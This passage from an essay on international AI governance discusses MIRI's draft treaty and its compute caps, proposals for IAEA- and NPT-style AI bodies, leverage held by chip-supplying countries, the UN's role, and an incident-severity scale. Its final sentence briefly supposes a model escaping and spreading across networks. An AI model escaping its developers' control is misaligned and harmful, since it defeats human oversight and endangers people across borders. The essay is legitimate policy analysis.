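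The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the advance towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. Members would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient.

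The treaty's designers believe that it would work technically if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead. Their compute threshold is a hundredth of the one in California's law, and DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the compute the treaty would allow. The treaty would be a halt, which goes far beyond the extra year or two that Amodei wants. A milder agreement could use higher thresholds, which would make hidden sites easier to find and require each side to give up less. It would also offer less protection, especially against models that improve through reinforcement learning.

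Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes institutions that would build on domestic regulation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. AI equivalents could check that national regulators were doing their jobs and that no country was training frontier models in secret.

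### Countries without frontier developers

An AI disaster could harm people in Brazil or Nigeria as badly as Americans. The Brazilian and Nigerian governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but they do have an interest in paying for restraint elsewhere. In the earlier example of $1,000 billion in expected damage, the leading country rejected a safety rule that would have left it $69 billion worse off but spared the rest of the world about $304 billion in damage. Other countries could have covered that loss and still been about $235 billion better off.

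Nobody is likely to raise $69 billion to pay the world's richest country to be careful, because collecting the money would itself be a collective-action problem. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have something more useful than money, because they host companies without which neither superpower could easily obtain the most advanced chips. They could make supplies conditional on safety rules, but all three depend on the United States for their defence and would hesitate to use this leverage against it.

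Other countries could also undermine a bargain between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two powers stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. A government that hosts large data centres could shorten that time by renting them to anyone. The two powers would therefore need most other countries to join eventually, but they could start without them.

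The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries that have yet to benefit much from AI will join an agreement only if they get a share of the benefits. The Montreal Protocol's fund solved a similar problem with China and India. China is already courting such countries, and Asia Times reports that in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the global South. An offer of cheap models and computing power could bring these countries into a safety agreement, or simply align them with whichever side makes the offer.

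The United Nations cannot force China or the United States to do anything, because each can veto a resolution in the Security Council. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that it generally cannot override governments on technology. But it can help governments agree on facts. It has set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting for all its members, including the many that were not invited to sign the Paris Call.

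Governments could also agree on what counts as an incident. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an international system for classifying AI risks, modelled on the IAEA's scale for nuclear events. That scale runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident such as Chernobyl. If the United States and China adopted a similar scale, they could agree to report any event above a certain level through their new channel within hours. Other governments could ask for the same warning, since a model that escapes in California or Hangzhou may reach their networks just as quickly.
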